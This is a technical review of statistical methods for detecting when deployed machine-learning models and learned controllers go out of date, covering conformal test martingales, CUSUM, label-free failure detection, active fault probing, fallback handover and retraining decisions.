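Measuring accuracy requires true outcomes, or labels, which are often scarce. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that instead measures disagreement between versions of a model. D3M trains a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution, so it can generate many versions of the model with slightly different predictions for the same case. For each batch of cases, it records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. Repeating this on held-out batches from before deployment gives a normal range, and D3M raises an alarm when a new batch's rate is above nearly all of that range.

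One test used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was clearly less accurate for other ages, and D3M detected the change. D3M gave erratic results on small batches of heart-disease data from different hospitals. It detected a harmful shift in 38% of tests with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and these rates varied widely between training runs. On microscope images of lymph nodes, it detected the shift in 89% of tests with 10 images and 99% with 50.

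The guarantees for D3M depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels. Some such assumption is necessary because D3M calculates its disagreement rate from inputs alone. If a new virus makes patients with the same vital signs twice as likely to die, the inputs can keep the same distribution while the model becomes badly wrong. Every statistic computed without labels then has the same distribution as before. Label-free monitoring can work only if errors rise mainly where the inputs also look different or the model becomes less certain.

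Zhang and colleagues note that label-free methods with guarantees against false alarms also rely on assumptions about the model's calibration, which are hard to verify. Their own method removes the need for them by using a few true labels. A second model supplies artificial labels for many cases, and the true labels correct its bias. In its basic form, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R = \hat R_{\text{artificial, many cases}} + \Big(\hat R_{\text{true, few cases}} - \hat R_{\text{artificial, few cases}}\Big).$$

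Suppose the error rate measured with artificial labels is 4% over 1,500 cases. Over 100 cases with true labels, the error rate is 5% when measured with the artificial labels and 9% when measured with the true ones. The corrected estimate is $4 + 9 - 5 = 8\%$. This estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, though a better second model makes it less noisy.

In an image-recognition test, one labelled and 15 unlabelled images arrived at each step while the researchers gradually added noise to the images. The average error passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free method raised none in the experiment. The combined method was thus a modest improvement over true labels alone, and it still needs the labelled cases to be a fair sample. If doctors confirm diagnoses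 only for patients who look unwell, the correction will be wrong for everyone else.

### The case for formal monitoring in digital health

Only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Existing checks are often manual and occasional, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices that a tool's performance has declined.

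One proposal for hospitals uses formal hypothesis tests with stated error rates. One test checks whether the data have changed, and another checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance $\tau$ that clinicians set in advance. The null hypothesis of the performance test is $M_0 - M_1 \le \tau$, where $M_0$ and $M_1$ are performance before and after deployment. Hospitals would run this test only after finding a change in the data, which reduces the number of labels they need. But concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, can leave the inputs unchanged, so the proposed test for it needs true outcomes from the start.

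A model can also get worse for some patients while its overall accuracy stays the same. If it is right for 90% of patients in each of two equally large groups, and later for 98% in one and 82% in the other, its overall accuracy is still 90%. Dolin and colleagues therefore suggest also testing whether errors have moved to different kinds of patients.

Their paper responds to supporters of three other approaches. They argue that continual learning, which updates the model with every new batch of data, does not make monitoring unnecessary. In their view, it needs a steady supply of true outcomes, makes it hard to say which version of the model a regulator approved, and can adapt to random fluctuations until accuracy falls unnoticed. Bayesian change-point detection continually updates the probability that a change has occurred. They object that it needs prior probabilities that clinics rarely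 have, and that it indicates when something changed but not for which patients. Conformal prediction attaches a range to each prediction, and a monitor can watch for signs that these ranges no longer fit. They call this signal blunt and late, and object that the method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the records carries no information.

The last objection also applies to their proposal. Their tests assume that records within each period are independent, which makes the records exchangeable if nothing has changed between periods. They leave data that are dependent over time to future work. That omission matters little for patients who arrive separately, but a great deal for a plant whose temperature barely changes between 2 and 2:05 p.m. Their reply to continual learning is more convincing, since a model that keeps changing needs an independent check at least as much as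 one that stays fixed.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never happen

If a model predicts death within 14 days, hospitals must wait two weeks to check its predictions. In the earlier example of steady drift, the guarantee expired after four days, ten days before the first outcomes from after deployment would arrive. Hospitals can use an earlier substitute, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that substitutes add noise and that their relation to the real outcome can drift.

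A useful prediction can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it, as with the blood-pressure warnings described earlier. Suppose a model warns operators that a server room will overheat that day. Without intervention, the room would overheat on 100 of 1,000 days. The model gives 120 warnings, which cover 90 of those 100 days. After each warning, the operators start a second chiller.

| | Nobody responds to warnings | Response prevents 80% of the overheating | Response prevents all of it |
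|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by overheating | 90 of 120 (75%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 0 of 120 |
| Overheating preceded by a warning | 90 of 100 (90%) | 18 of 28 (64%) | 0 of 10 |

The model is the same in all three columns, but its record looks worse the more useful it is. If the operators prevent every event the model predicts, the only overheating left is what it missed. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would raise an alarm and might lead the operators to switch off a model that prevents 90 incidents. Operators may also make the reverse mistake, attributing the falling numbers to their own success when the model has really deteriorated.

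The operators could ignore a few warnings at random and see what happens, but that exposes the servers to the harm the model is meant to prevent. It is safer to predict something that can still be observed after the operators respond, such as the next temperature. A model that predicts the next temperature using the second chiller as an input should be accurate whether or not the chiller is running. Next-state prediction error therefore avoids this blind spot if the log contains enough examples of the response.

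### Faults that current behaviour hides

Some faults don't change anything a monitor records. If a backup pump seizes while the policy uses only the main pump, every temperature, pressure and electricity reading stays normal. The fault becomes dangerous only when a heatwave requires both pumps, or a fallback controller takes over and relies on equipment the learned policy has left idle for months.

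Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, prove that no amount of passive observation can reveal a fault that affects only state-action pairs the policy never visits. The probability of any sequence of states and actions is the product of the policy's probability of choosing each action and the plant's probability of moving to each next state. The fault changes only the plant's probabilities for the affected pairs. Because the policy never visits those pairs, every sequence has the same probability with or without the fault. Detecting the fault therefore requires an action that the policy would not otherwise take.

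The method therefore uses short test pulses. In simulations of six robots, each robot normally used one actuator, such as a joint motor. In 80% of trials, one of its other actuators dropped to 35% of its strength at an unknown time. Later the robot received a task that could depend on the weakened actuator. The method had time for about five tests between the two events, each an eight-step pulse to a chosen actuator.

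For each pulse, let $r$ be the difference between the observed response and the response predicted for a healthy robot. Let $h$ be the difference that a model predicts for a fault in the actuator under test. The score is

$$S = \frac{r \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

The score is large when the robot departs from normal in the way this fault would cause. If $h = (0.3, 0.4)$ and $r = (0.2, 0.4)$, the score is 0.44, compared with 0.5 for an exact match. The method uses the scores to update the probability of a fault in each actuator, and picks the next test based on how much that test should reduce the expected loss on future tasks.

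| Simulated robot | Actuators that might be faulty | Faults detected, chosen tests | Faults detected, random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| Half-cheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 8.5% |
| Walker | 5 | 73.5% | 30.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 8.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 3.5% |

The method probably did poorly on the humanoid largely because five tests cannot cover 16 actuators. Across the hopper, half-cheetah, walker and ant, it detected 75.6% of faults, with an average delay of 14.9 rounds, or about three test opportunities. The best competing method detected 59.5%.

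After an alarm, the robot can make up to two more test runs to estimate how much strength the actuator has left. The method then adjusts the policy for each possible task and calculates a lower limit on its performance, called a certificate. If the limit is too low, the robot uses a fallback policy for that task. The certificates should be wrong at most 10% of the time, but they were wrong 15.4% of the time on those four robots and 26.7% of the time on two other simulated walking robots with fault severities absent from the calibration data. Nguyen and Huynh state that the certificates are not formal safety guarantees.

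### The risk of test actions

A stronger pulse gives clearer evidence but disturbs the machine more. When Nguyen and Huynh raised the pulse strength from 0.10 to 0.25, the average error in estimated actuator strength fell from 0.258 to 0.193. Raising it to 0.35 lowered the error to 0.178 but hardly improved performance on the later task, so they settled on 0.25. They did not place safety limits on the pulses and left tests designed under such limits to future work. Each simulated test also began from a saved state, which a real robot could not return to if it fell during a test.

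Choosing how often to test involves a similar compromise. Suppose a backup pump develops a hidden fault about once every five years. With a test every 30 days, a fault stays hidden for 15 days on average, so the plant has no working backup about 0.8% of the time. Weekly tests cut this to 0.2%, but they start the pump about four times as often, and each start wears the pump and could damage it.

Test actions are also hard to justify with the support-based safety argument, because the log may not contain them and the fault a test is meant to find can make the test dangerous. This is less of a problem if operators ran regular tests while the log was being recorded, because the same tests are then part of the support. Operators can also test the backup pump on a mild night, when the main pump can carry the whole load if something goes wrong. Such a test shows that the backup starts, but not that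 it can deliver full flow on the hottest afternoon of the year.

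## How do statistical tests decide that the data are out of date?

Any signal that operators monitor, such as the error of a next-state model, fluctuates even when the plant has not changed. A statistical test can separate this variation from a real change, but the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test covers only one use. Suppose operators compare each day's prediction errors with those in the log, and raise an alarm if chance would produce such an unusual day only 1% of the time. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, after 100 days and 97% after a year. A test every five minutes would produce almost three false alarms a day on average.

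A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also makes real changes harder to detect, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 1% over a year of daily tests, operators would have to run each test at a level of about 0.003% and know in advance how many tests they would run. Testing all the data collected so far each day doesn't help either, because an ordinary test repeated for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing has changed.

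### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Another kind of test measures evidence of change by the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit and bets before each observation at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. If the plant is unchanged, the gambler's wealth is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The gambler then cannot profit on average, however long the game lasts, so a large fortune is evidence that the plant has changed.

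Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, describes a widely used version, the conformal test martingale. It works as follows:

1. Give each observation a score, $s$, that is higher for stranger observations. In a chiller plant this could be the size of the error in predicting the next temperature.
2. Rank the new score among all the scores so far, including itself.
3. Turn the rank into a p-value, the share of scores that are at least as high. Ties are broken with a random number $u_n$ between 0 and 1:

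$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n: s_i > s_n\} + u_n\,\#\{i \le n: s_i = s_n\}}{n}.$$

4. Before seeing the p-value, choose a bet, which is a function $f(p)$ that is never negative and averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1.
5. Multiply the wealth by $f(p_n)$.

If the new score is the fourth highest of 100, for example, the p-value lies between 0.03 and 0.04. The method works for any distribution of scores and assumes only that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter. Under this assumption, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier ones were, which makes the bets fair.

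One possible bet is $f(p) = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$. It increases the wealth when the p-value is below 0.25 and reduces it otherwise, by half at worst. Five unusual observations in a row could have this effect:

| Observation | p-value | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 78.1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 195.3 |

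The operators decide in advance how much wealth counts as an alarm, using a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. If $M_n$ is the wealth after $n$ observations and nothing has changed, then for any threshold $C \ge 1$

$$\Pr\big(M_n \ge C \text{ for some } n\big) \le \frac{1}{C}.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing when their wealth reaches $C$. The game is fair, so the average wealth at the end cannot exceed 1. If the chance of reaching $C$ were greater than $1/C$, those outcomes alone would push the average above 1. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, even if the operators check the wealth every five minutes for decades. In the example, the alarm comes at the fifth observation. The p-value of 0.01 at the second observation would have raised an alarm in the daily test above, but here it only multiplies the wealth by five.

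A bet detects only the changes it is designed to profit from. If a sensor sticks and its readings become easy to predict, the scores fall, the p-values move towards 1 and the bet $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ loses money. Many tests therefore divide the wealth among several bets. Straight lines of the form $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$, with positive and negative $\epsilon$, are a common choice, but they can miss a change that makes very high and very low p-values more common by the same amount. Hallberg Szabadváry adds curved bets that profit from such changes.

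### How new data come to look normal

The standard martingale adds every new score to the pool it uses for comparison. After a change, the pool fills with scores from the changed plant, and further scores of the same kind stop looking strange. This problem is known as contamination.

Suppose the pool holds 100 scores when a compressor fault makes every later prediction error larger than any from before the fault. Each new score is then larger than the 100 old scores, but its rank among the scores since the fault is random. The p-value of the $m$-th score after the fault is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $m/(100+m)$.

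| Scores since the fault | Share of the pool | Average p-value | Typical effect of the bet $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ on wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.005 | × 8.3 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.10 | × 1.8 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.25 | × 1.2 |
| 212 | 68% | 0.34 | × 1.0 |
| 400 | 80% | 0.40 | × 0.9 |

After 212 scores, the gambler typically starts to lose money, although the fault is still there. A fault this obvious would have raised the alarm long before then, but a subtle one may never raise it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated changes that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. When the change came at the very start, the martingales did not grow, because the data were consistent from then on. When it came slightly later, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it.

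Comparing every new score with a fixed set of old ones would avoid contamination but make the bets unfair. Suppose the median of the fixed set happens to be lower than the plant's true median, so that 55% of normal scores lie above it. New scores will then keep looking slightly high, and a gambler who notices can grow rich even though the plant hasn't changed. If each new score is instead added to the pool after it is compared, later scores gradually correct such an error.

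Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, charge the gambler for this uncertainty. With $n$ reference scores, the charge on a bet is proportional to

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the reference set is more misleading than the charge allows for. With 1,000 scores and $\delta = 0.1$, the average p-value has to differ from 0.5 by more than 0.039 before betting pays. In their experiments this test was faster than the standard one when the reference set had at least about 500 scores. With 20 scores, $\epsilon$ is 0.27, more than half of the largest possible difference.

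### Two improvements from autumn 2026

In September, Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replaced the charge with exact odds. The $n$ reference scores divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps. At first, a new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. A gap that catches many scores is probably wide, so its odds rise. If $N_j$ of the first $t-1$ new scores fell into gap $j$, the chance that the next one does is

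$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}.$$

With 99 reference scores, a new score starts with a 1% chance of landing in each gap. If five of the first 100 new scores land in the top gap, its chance rises to 6/200, or 3%. The gambler has to beat these updated odds, so a reference set that happens to be slightly low no longer provides a profit on average.

Kuang and Xia tested the method on photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar faults, using a classifier's uncertainty about each image as the score. The table gives the number of degraded images each test needed to detect 80% of the changes, with a false-alarm limit of 5%.

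| Reference images | Kuang and Xia | Standard test with a growing pool | Shaer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

On simulated data with 1,000 reference scores, the advantage over Shaer and colleagues' test was smaller, at 10% to 23% fewer observations. In another simulation, the scores spread out while their centre stayed the same. All the tests that bet on a rise or fall almost always missed this change, but a version that bets on the distance from the centre detected it nearly every time.

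Kuang and Xia also prove a limit on detection that holds however long monitoring continues. An endless stream of new scores would determine the new distribution exactly, but a test that works for every distribution still has only $n$ reference scores from the old one. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and drift raises their mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 reference scores and a false-alarm limit of 5%, no such test can detect the change more than 26% of the time. With 1,000 reference scores, the maximum is 94%.

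*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) deals with changes that come late. A gambler who keeps betting while the plant is unchanged usually loses. With the bet $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, wealth typically shrinks by 18% per observation, so one unit falls to about four billionths of a unit after 100 observations without a change. It would then take 27 p-values of 0.04 in a row for wealth to reach 100, compared with six at the start.

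Their solution divides the initial unit among an endless series of gamblers. One gambler starts betting at each observation, having kept its share in cash until then. The gambler who starts after 8,000 quiet observations has only about a millionth of a unit, but has lost none of it. To reach a threshold of 20, this share has to grow about 19-million-fold. If each observation multiplies it by 1.5, that takes 42 observations, compared with eight for a gambler who starts with the whole unit. The extra delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period, and Liu and colleagues prove that any test with a fixed limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm must have an extra delay of this kind.

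On degraded photographs with 1,000 reference images, the median delay in detecting a change after 8,000 clean images was 51 images, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' test. When the simulated change came immediately, the two methods were about equally fast. Liu and colleagues' method keeps the penalty for uncertainty, so it still needs a fairly large reference set. Kuang and Xia's method works with a small one, but its bound on the delay grows with the square root of the time before the change. Liu and colleagues' method is therefore better suited to a plant with a long log and rare faults, and Kuang and Xia's to a plant that has just had an overhaul.

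### How long detection takes

Some operators can accept an occasional false alarm if the average time between false alarms is long enough. Others need to limit the chance of ever raising one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that no test can meet both aims, because a test with a finite average time between false alarms is certain to raise one eventually.

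The classic method for this aim is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. In its simplest form it requires the distribution of the observations before the change, $f_0$, and after it, $f_1$. It keeps a running sum,

$$W_t = \max\Big\{0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\Big\},$$

and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Normal observations tend to lower the sum, but never below zero, so a long quiet period leaves no losses to recover. After the change, each observation raises the sum on average by the relative entropy between the two distributions. This is the information per observation, $I$, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If $T_{\text{false}}$ is the mean number of observations between false alarms, the delay is approximately

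$$\frac{\log T_{\text{false}}}{I}.$$

Suppose a chiller plant takes a reading every five minutes and its operators accept one false alarm per 10,000 readings, or about one every 35 days. A change that provides 0.05 nats of evidence per reading, such as a shift of about a third of a standard deviation in a normally distributed error, then takes about $9.21/0.05 = 184$ readings to detect, or 15 hours.

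For a change of 0.0005 nats, the formula gives a delay of 18,421 readings, or 64 days. But the formula is accurate only when the delay is much shorter than the average time between false alarms, and here it is longer. A finer approximation, which treats the sum as a continuous random walk, gives about eight days for a CUSUM tuned to this change.

Some changes that are dangerous over many steps provide even less information. When an action's chance of overheating a room rises from 2% to 2.1%, as in the earlier example, each use of the action provides about 0.000025 nats. If the test gives a false alarm every 10,000 uses, the average wait for an alarm after the change is about 6,500 uses by the finer approximation, so an alarm is only weak evidence of a change.

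Operators rarely know $f_1$, or even $f_0$. Conformal versions of CUSUM need neither, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay of the older ones can grow with the square root of $T_{\text{false}}$ instead of its logarithm. Their version restarts the bets at every possible time of change and learns the score from the data. Its delay reaches $\log T_{\text{false}}/I$ in the limit of long quiet periods and rare false alarms. It also limits early false alarms, which a large $T_{\text{false}}$ alone does not rule out. With $T_{\text{false}} = 10{,}000$, the chance of a false alarm on the first day is at most 2.9%.

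### Tolerating harmless change

All these tests look for any change in the scores, so a test with a reference set from the summer may raise an alarm every winter, even if the model is as accurate as expected for cold weather. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the p-values so that a different mix of familiar inputs does not count as a change. It weights each reference score by how common its input is now, divided by how common it was in the reference set.

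Suppose 80 of 100 reference scores come from warm days and 20 from cold days, but cold days now make up half of all days. Each warm-day score then gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, and each cold-day score gets a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. If four warm-day scores and ten cold-day scores are higher than the new score, the unweighted p-value is about 0.14. The weighted p-value is $(4 \times 0.625 + 10 \times 2.5)/100$, or about 0.28, so the new score looks less unusual.

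WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When this one grows large, WATCH starts to estimate the weights, and the two results together suggest a cause:

| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | A harmless change in the mix of inputs |
| Large | Alarm | Inputs too different from the reference set for weights to correct |
| Small | Alarm | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

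For a next-state model, the inputs are the state and action and the outcome is the next state, so the last row of the table corresponds to changed transition probabilities. The middle row includes gaps in data coverage, since no weight can make up for a reference set with no cold days.

In a test on US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 observations in a way that made spending easier to predict. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed instead, the weighted martingale raised an alarm after an average of 116 observations, compared with 115 for the standard one.

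A more direct way to ignore harmless changes is to bet against the claim that a model's error rate is below a limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed such tests, and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also uses betting to detect when a system exceeds its permitted risk. In the WATCH experiments, however, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 observations to detect the same change in the medical data, and the martingales were more than three times as fast on all three datasets.

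The weighted test needs the assumption that, once the past values are known, their order does not affect the next observation. Early versions of the WATCH paper left this assumption out. The paper's experiments are unaffected because their observations are independent, but successive readings from a chiller plant are dependent, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over to them.

### When the test's own assumption fails

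*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows how badly such dependence can affect a martingale. The paper studies models that forecast the next 96 steps of a series, such as electricity use or traffic (96 steps would be eight hours at five-minute intervals). Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so one unusual value affects 96 scores in a row, and the martingale counts each score as separate evidence.

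In simulations where nothing changed, a threshold of 20 should produce false alarms in at most about 3 of 60 runs. The martingale crossed the threshold in 2 or 3 runs when every forecast had fresh values, but in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared values.

Using only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee in the simulation with a fixed, correct model, but it also slows detection. If each remaining score carries 0.05 nats, collecting the 184 observations in the earlier example takes 61 days instead of 15 hours, because there is only one score every eight hours.

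Han and colleagues were mainly interested in systems that use the same errors to update a model and to monitor it. In these systems, an update can look like a change in the data. In another simulation with unchanged data, the scores rose as the adapting system improved its estimate of the noise, and the martingale crossed the threshold in all 60 runs. It crossed in one run when the estimate was held fixed. On real data, models that never adapted also produced false alarms in all 45 runs, because forecast errors at neighbouring times are related.

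Adaptation can also hide a real change. When Han and colleagues added a lasting shift to the data, the adapting model's errors returned to normal within 96 steps. Within 960 steps, a detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the errors of the frozen original model, and in none when it monitored those of the adapted model. The detector also raised no alarms for the frozen model in the matching runs without a shift.

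If a next-state model adapts to a fouled condenser, its predictions become accurate again, but the policy's safety argument still relies on the old transition probabilities. A test can still detect the change by using a frozen copy of the original model. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) instead monitor the error of the adapting model to find when adaptation is not enough and the model needs retraining. An alarm can also trigger retraining in other systems, as Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) argue in *Retrain or not retrain*.

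### Prediction ranges that adjust themselves

The same ranks can also produce a range for each prediction. Suppose a model has made 99 predictions of water temperature, and the 90th smallest error was 0.6 degrees. If the errors are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The range within 0.6 degrees of the next prediction therefore contains the true temperature at least 90% of the time. This percentage is called the prediction-set coverage.

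Prediction-set coverage differs from data coverage, which concerns the state-action pairs in the log. A range from 0 to 100 degrees has perfect prediction-set coverage for chilled water even if the log contains no record of the action. Conversely, a log with thousands of records of every action can produce ranges that are far too narrow after a sensor or a compressor changes. The loss of coverage after a shift also varies between models. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found that prediction-set coverage fell by different amounts in eight supply-chain prediction tasks that went through the same shift during the COVID-19 pandemic.

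Adaptive conformal methods widen the range after a miss and narrow it after a success. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a well-known version in 2021. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the miss rate used to set the range at step $t$, and $e_t$ equal 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. After each outcome the method sets

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \kappa(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\kappa$ is a small step size. With a 10% target and $\kappa = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a success raises it by 0.001. If $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, the range includes every possible value and cannot miss, and if it reaches 1, the range is empty and must miss. These two limits keep $\alpha_t$ between $-\kappa$ and $1+\kappa$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

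$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1|}{\kappa T} \le \frac{0.91}{0.01\,T} = \frac{91}{T}$$

for a start at $\alpha_1 = 0.1$. After 10,000 steps, or 35 days of five-minute readings, the average miss rate must lie between 9.1% and 10.9%. The calculation uses no probabilities at all, so it holds whether the plant drifts, jumps or reacts to the controller.

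However, it restores only the long-run average miss rate. After a day and a half without a miss, $\alpha_t$ can climb from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes the ranges much narrower. If a heatwave begins the next morning, up to 79 of that day's 288 ranges (27%) can miss. The miss rate for particular actions can also be much higher than the average. If a controller runs the pump at 80% speed in one step out of twenty, the range can be wrong at every one of those steps while the overall miss rate stays at 10%.

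## What should an operator do once coverage has lapsed?

When an alarm sounds or a guarantee expires, the operator of a chiller plant no longer has good evidence that the learned policy is safe. The building still needs cooling, so the operator has to put another controller in charge at once. The operator can then take longer to find out what changed, collect data, retrain the policy, test it and decide whether to bring it back.

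### Handing over control

A fallback controller is a simpler controller that operators trust to take over from a learned policy. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an advanced controller runs the machine until the machine nears a state from which a simple controller could not recover it. The simple controller then takes over. In the 2021 chiller trial, the engineers' fixed rules were the fallback.

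Handing over too readily wastes money. In the earlier example of a plant that can run one chiller or two, the second chiller costs 4 units a day in lost savings but cuts the cost of a trip from 100 units to 20. Running both is cheaper on average if the daily chance of a trip is above 5%. Suppose that chance is 1% if an alarm is false and 20% if it is real. The operator should then switch to two chillers once a real fault is more than about 21% likely, rather than wait for certainty.

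The fallback can be unsafe too, because engineers usually tune it for the plant as it was before the change. Suppose the compressor shuts down at 11 bar, and the fallback responds to high pressure by running the condenser pump at full speed. When the condenser was clean, the pressure rose another 0.6 bar after the handover before it fell, so engineers set the handover at 10.2 bar to leave a margin of 0.2 bar. With scale in the condenser, the pressure rises 1.0 bar after the handover and peaks at 11.2 bar. The compressor shuts down, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

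The fallback is often the controller that produced the log. With the fouled condenser, returning control to the operators' rules does not help, because those rules also run the pump at the speed that now trips the compressor. Active drift can also make the fallback unsuitable. If a learned policy has led tenants to buy heaters, the old rules take over a building they were never tuned for.

A fallback that relies on a faulty sensor will have the same error, but a wide margin can absorb it. With the sensor described earlier, which read 1.5°F low, a fallback set to 42°F keeps the water at 43.5°F, within its 44°F limit, but one set to 43°F lets it reach 44.5°F. Spare capacity, wide margins and separate sensors therefore matter more than simplicity. Some machines can stop, but a plant that cools a hospital or a server room can't, so its fallback has to keep working in conditions that nobody has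 diagnosed. Operators can only find out whether it does by testing it regularly in current conditions.

### Finding out what changed

The sensors are the best place to start, because wrong readings would mislead every later step. An engineer with a calibrated thermometer can rule out a bad temperature probe in minutes. The diagnosis then decides whether the policy needs retraining at all, and which old records are still useful:

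| Finding | Response | Value of the old records |
|---|---|---|
| A temperature sensor reads low | Recalibrate it | Good from before the sensor drifted; later ones need correcting |
| Scale in the condenser | Clean it | Good again after cleaning |
| A new compressor with a different capacity | Collect data and retrain | Out of date wherever the compressor affects the result |
| A heatwave hotter than any in the log | Collect data in the new conditions | Valid but incomplete |
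| Tenants now use heaters | Retrain, or change what made them buy heaters | Uncertain, since tenants may keep the heaters |

Retraining before a repair can do harm. If engineers retrain the policy while the condenser is fouled and clean the condenser a week later, the new policy will no longer match the plant.

### Collecting new data

While the fallback runs the plant, the log records only the fallback's choices. If the fallback follows fixed rules, a month of this data shows how the plant behaves now but gives a learner few alternative actions to compare. Operators can add small planned variations, such as running a pump slightly faster on mild nights when a second chiller is on standby.

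Records of such variations accumulate slowly. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in 30 days. If these are spread evenly across 100 states and the operators vary 5% of them, each state gets about four records of the alternative action per month. With two actions and a 10% failure probability, the pessimism penalty is then about 1.4, which exceeds any reward between 0 and 1. Lowering it to 0.3 takes 100 records per state, or almost two years. Operators therefore have to concentrate the variations on the few states where the diagnosis does not settle which action to take.

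A quiet monitor is weak evidence during this period, because the fallback may never use the pump setting that caused the alarm.

### When to retrain

If the fallback is safe, the operator can decide when to retrain based mainly on cost, because a delay loses savings but does not endanger anyone. Without a safe fallback, the operator also has to consider the safety risk of delaying.

Many organisations retrain on a fixed schedule. Suppose retraining costs $c$, and each day of age adds $g$ to the daily cost of the policy's errors. Retraining every $T$ days then costs on average

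$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}$$

per day, which is smallest at $T = \sqrt{2c/g}$. For $c = 200$ and $g = 0.04$, the best interval is 100 days. If retraining costs almost nothing, as when the cooling plants' controller retrained every day, the interval can be very short. A schedule needs no detector, but a fault that appears on a random day waits 50 days on average for the next retraining.

An alarm can shorten that wait. However, an alarm indicates that the data have changed, and the change may be too small for a new model to earn back its cost. A cost-based rule compares the two directly. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, define the total cost of a schedule over $T$ periods as

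$$\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t,$$

where $R$ is the number of retrainings and $e_t$ is the error rate in period $t$ of the model then in use. The number $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If retraining costs €2,000 and a period has 10,000 predictions at €2 per mistake, $\alpha$ is 0.1. A retraining that lowers the error rate by two percentage points then breaks even after five periods.

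The difficulty is that the future error rates are unknown, including those of models that nobody has trained yet. The method forecasts them as follows:

1. It takes the models trained in past periods and measures each one's error rate on later data.
2. It fits a simple linear regression that predicts the error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and measures of how far the data have shifted.
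3. It simulates the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the present model, allowing for uncertainty in the forecasts and for later decisions under the same rule.
4. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining than without.
5. It adds each new result to the regression and repeats the decision in the next period.

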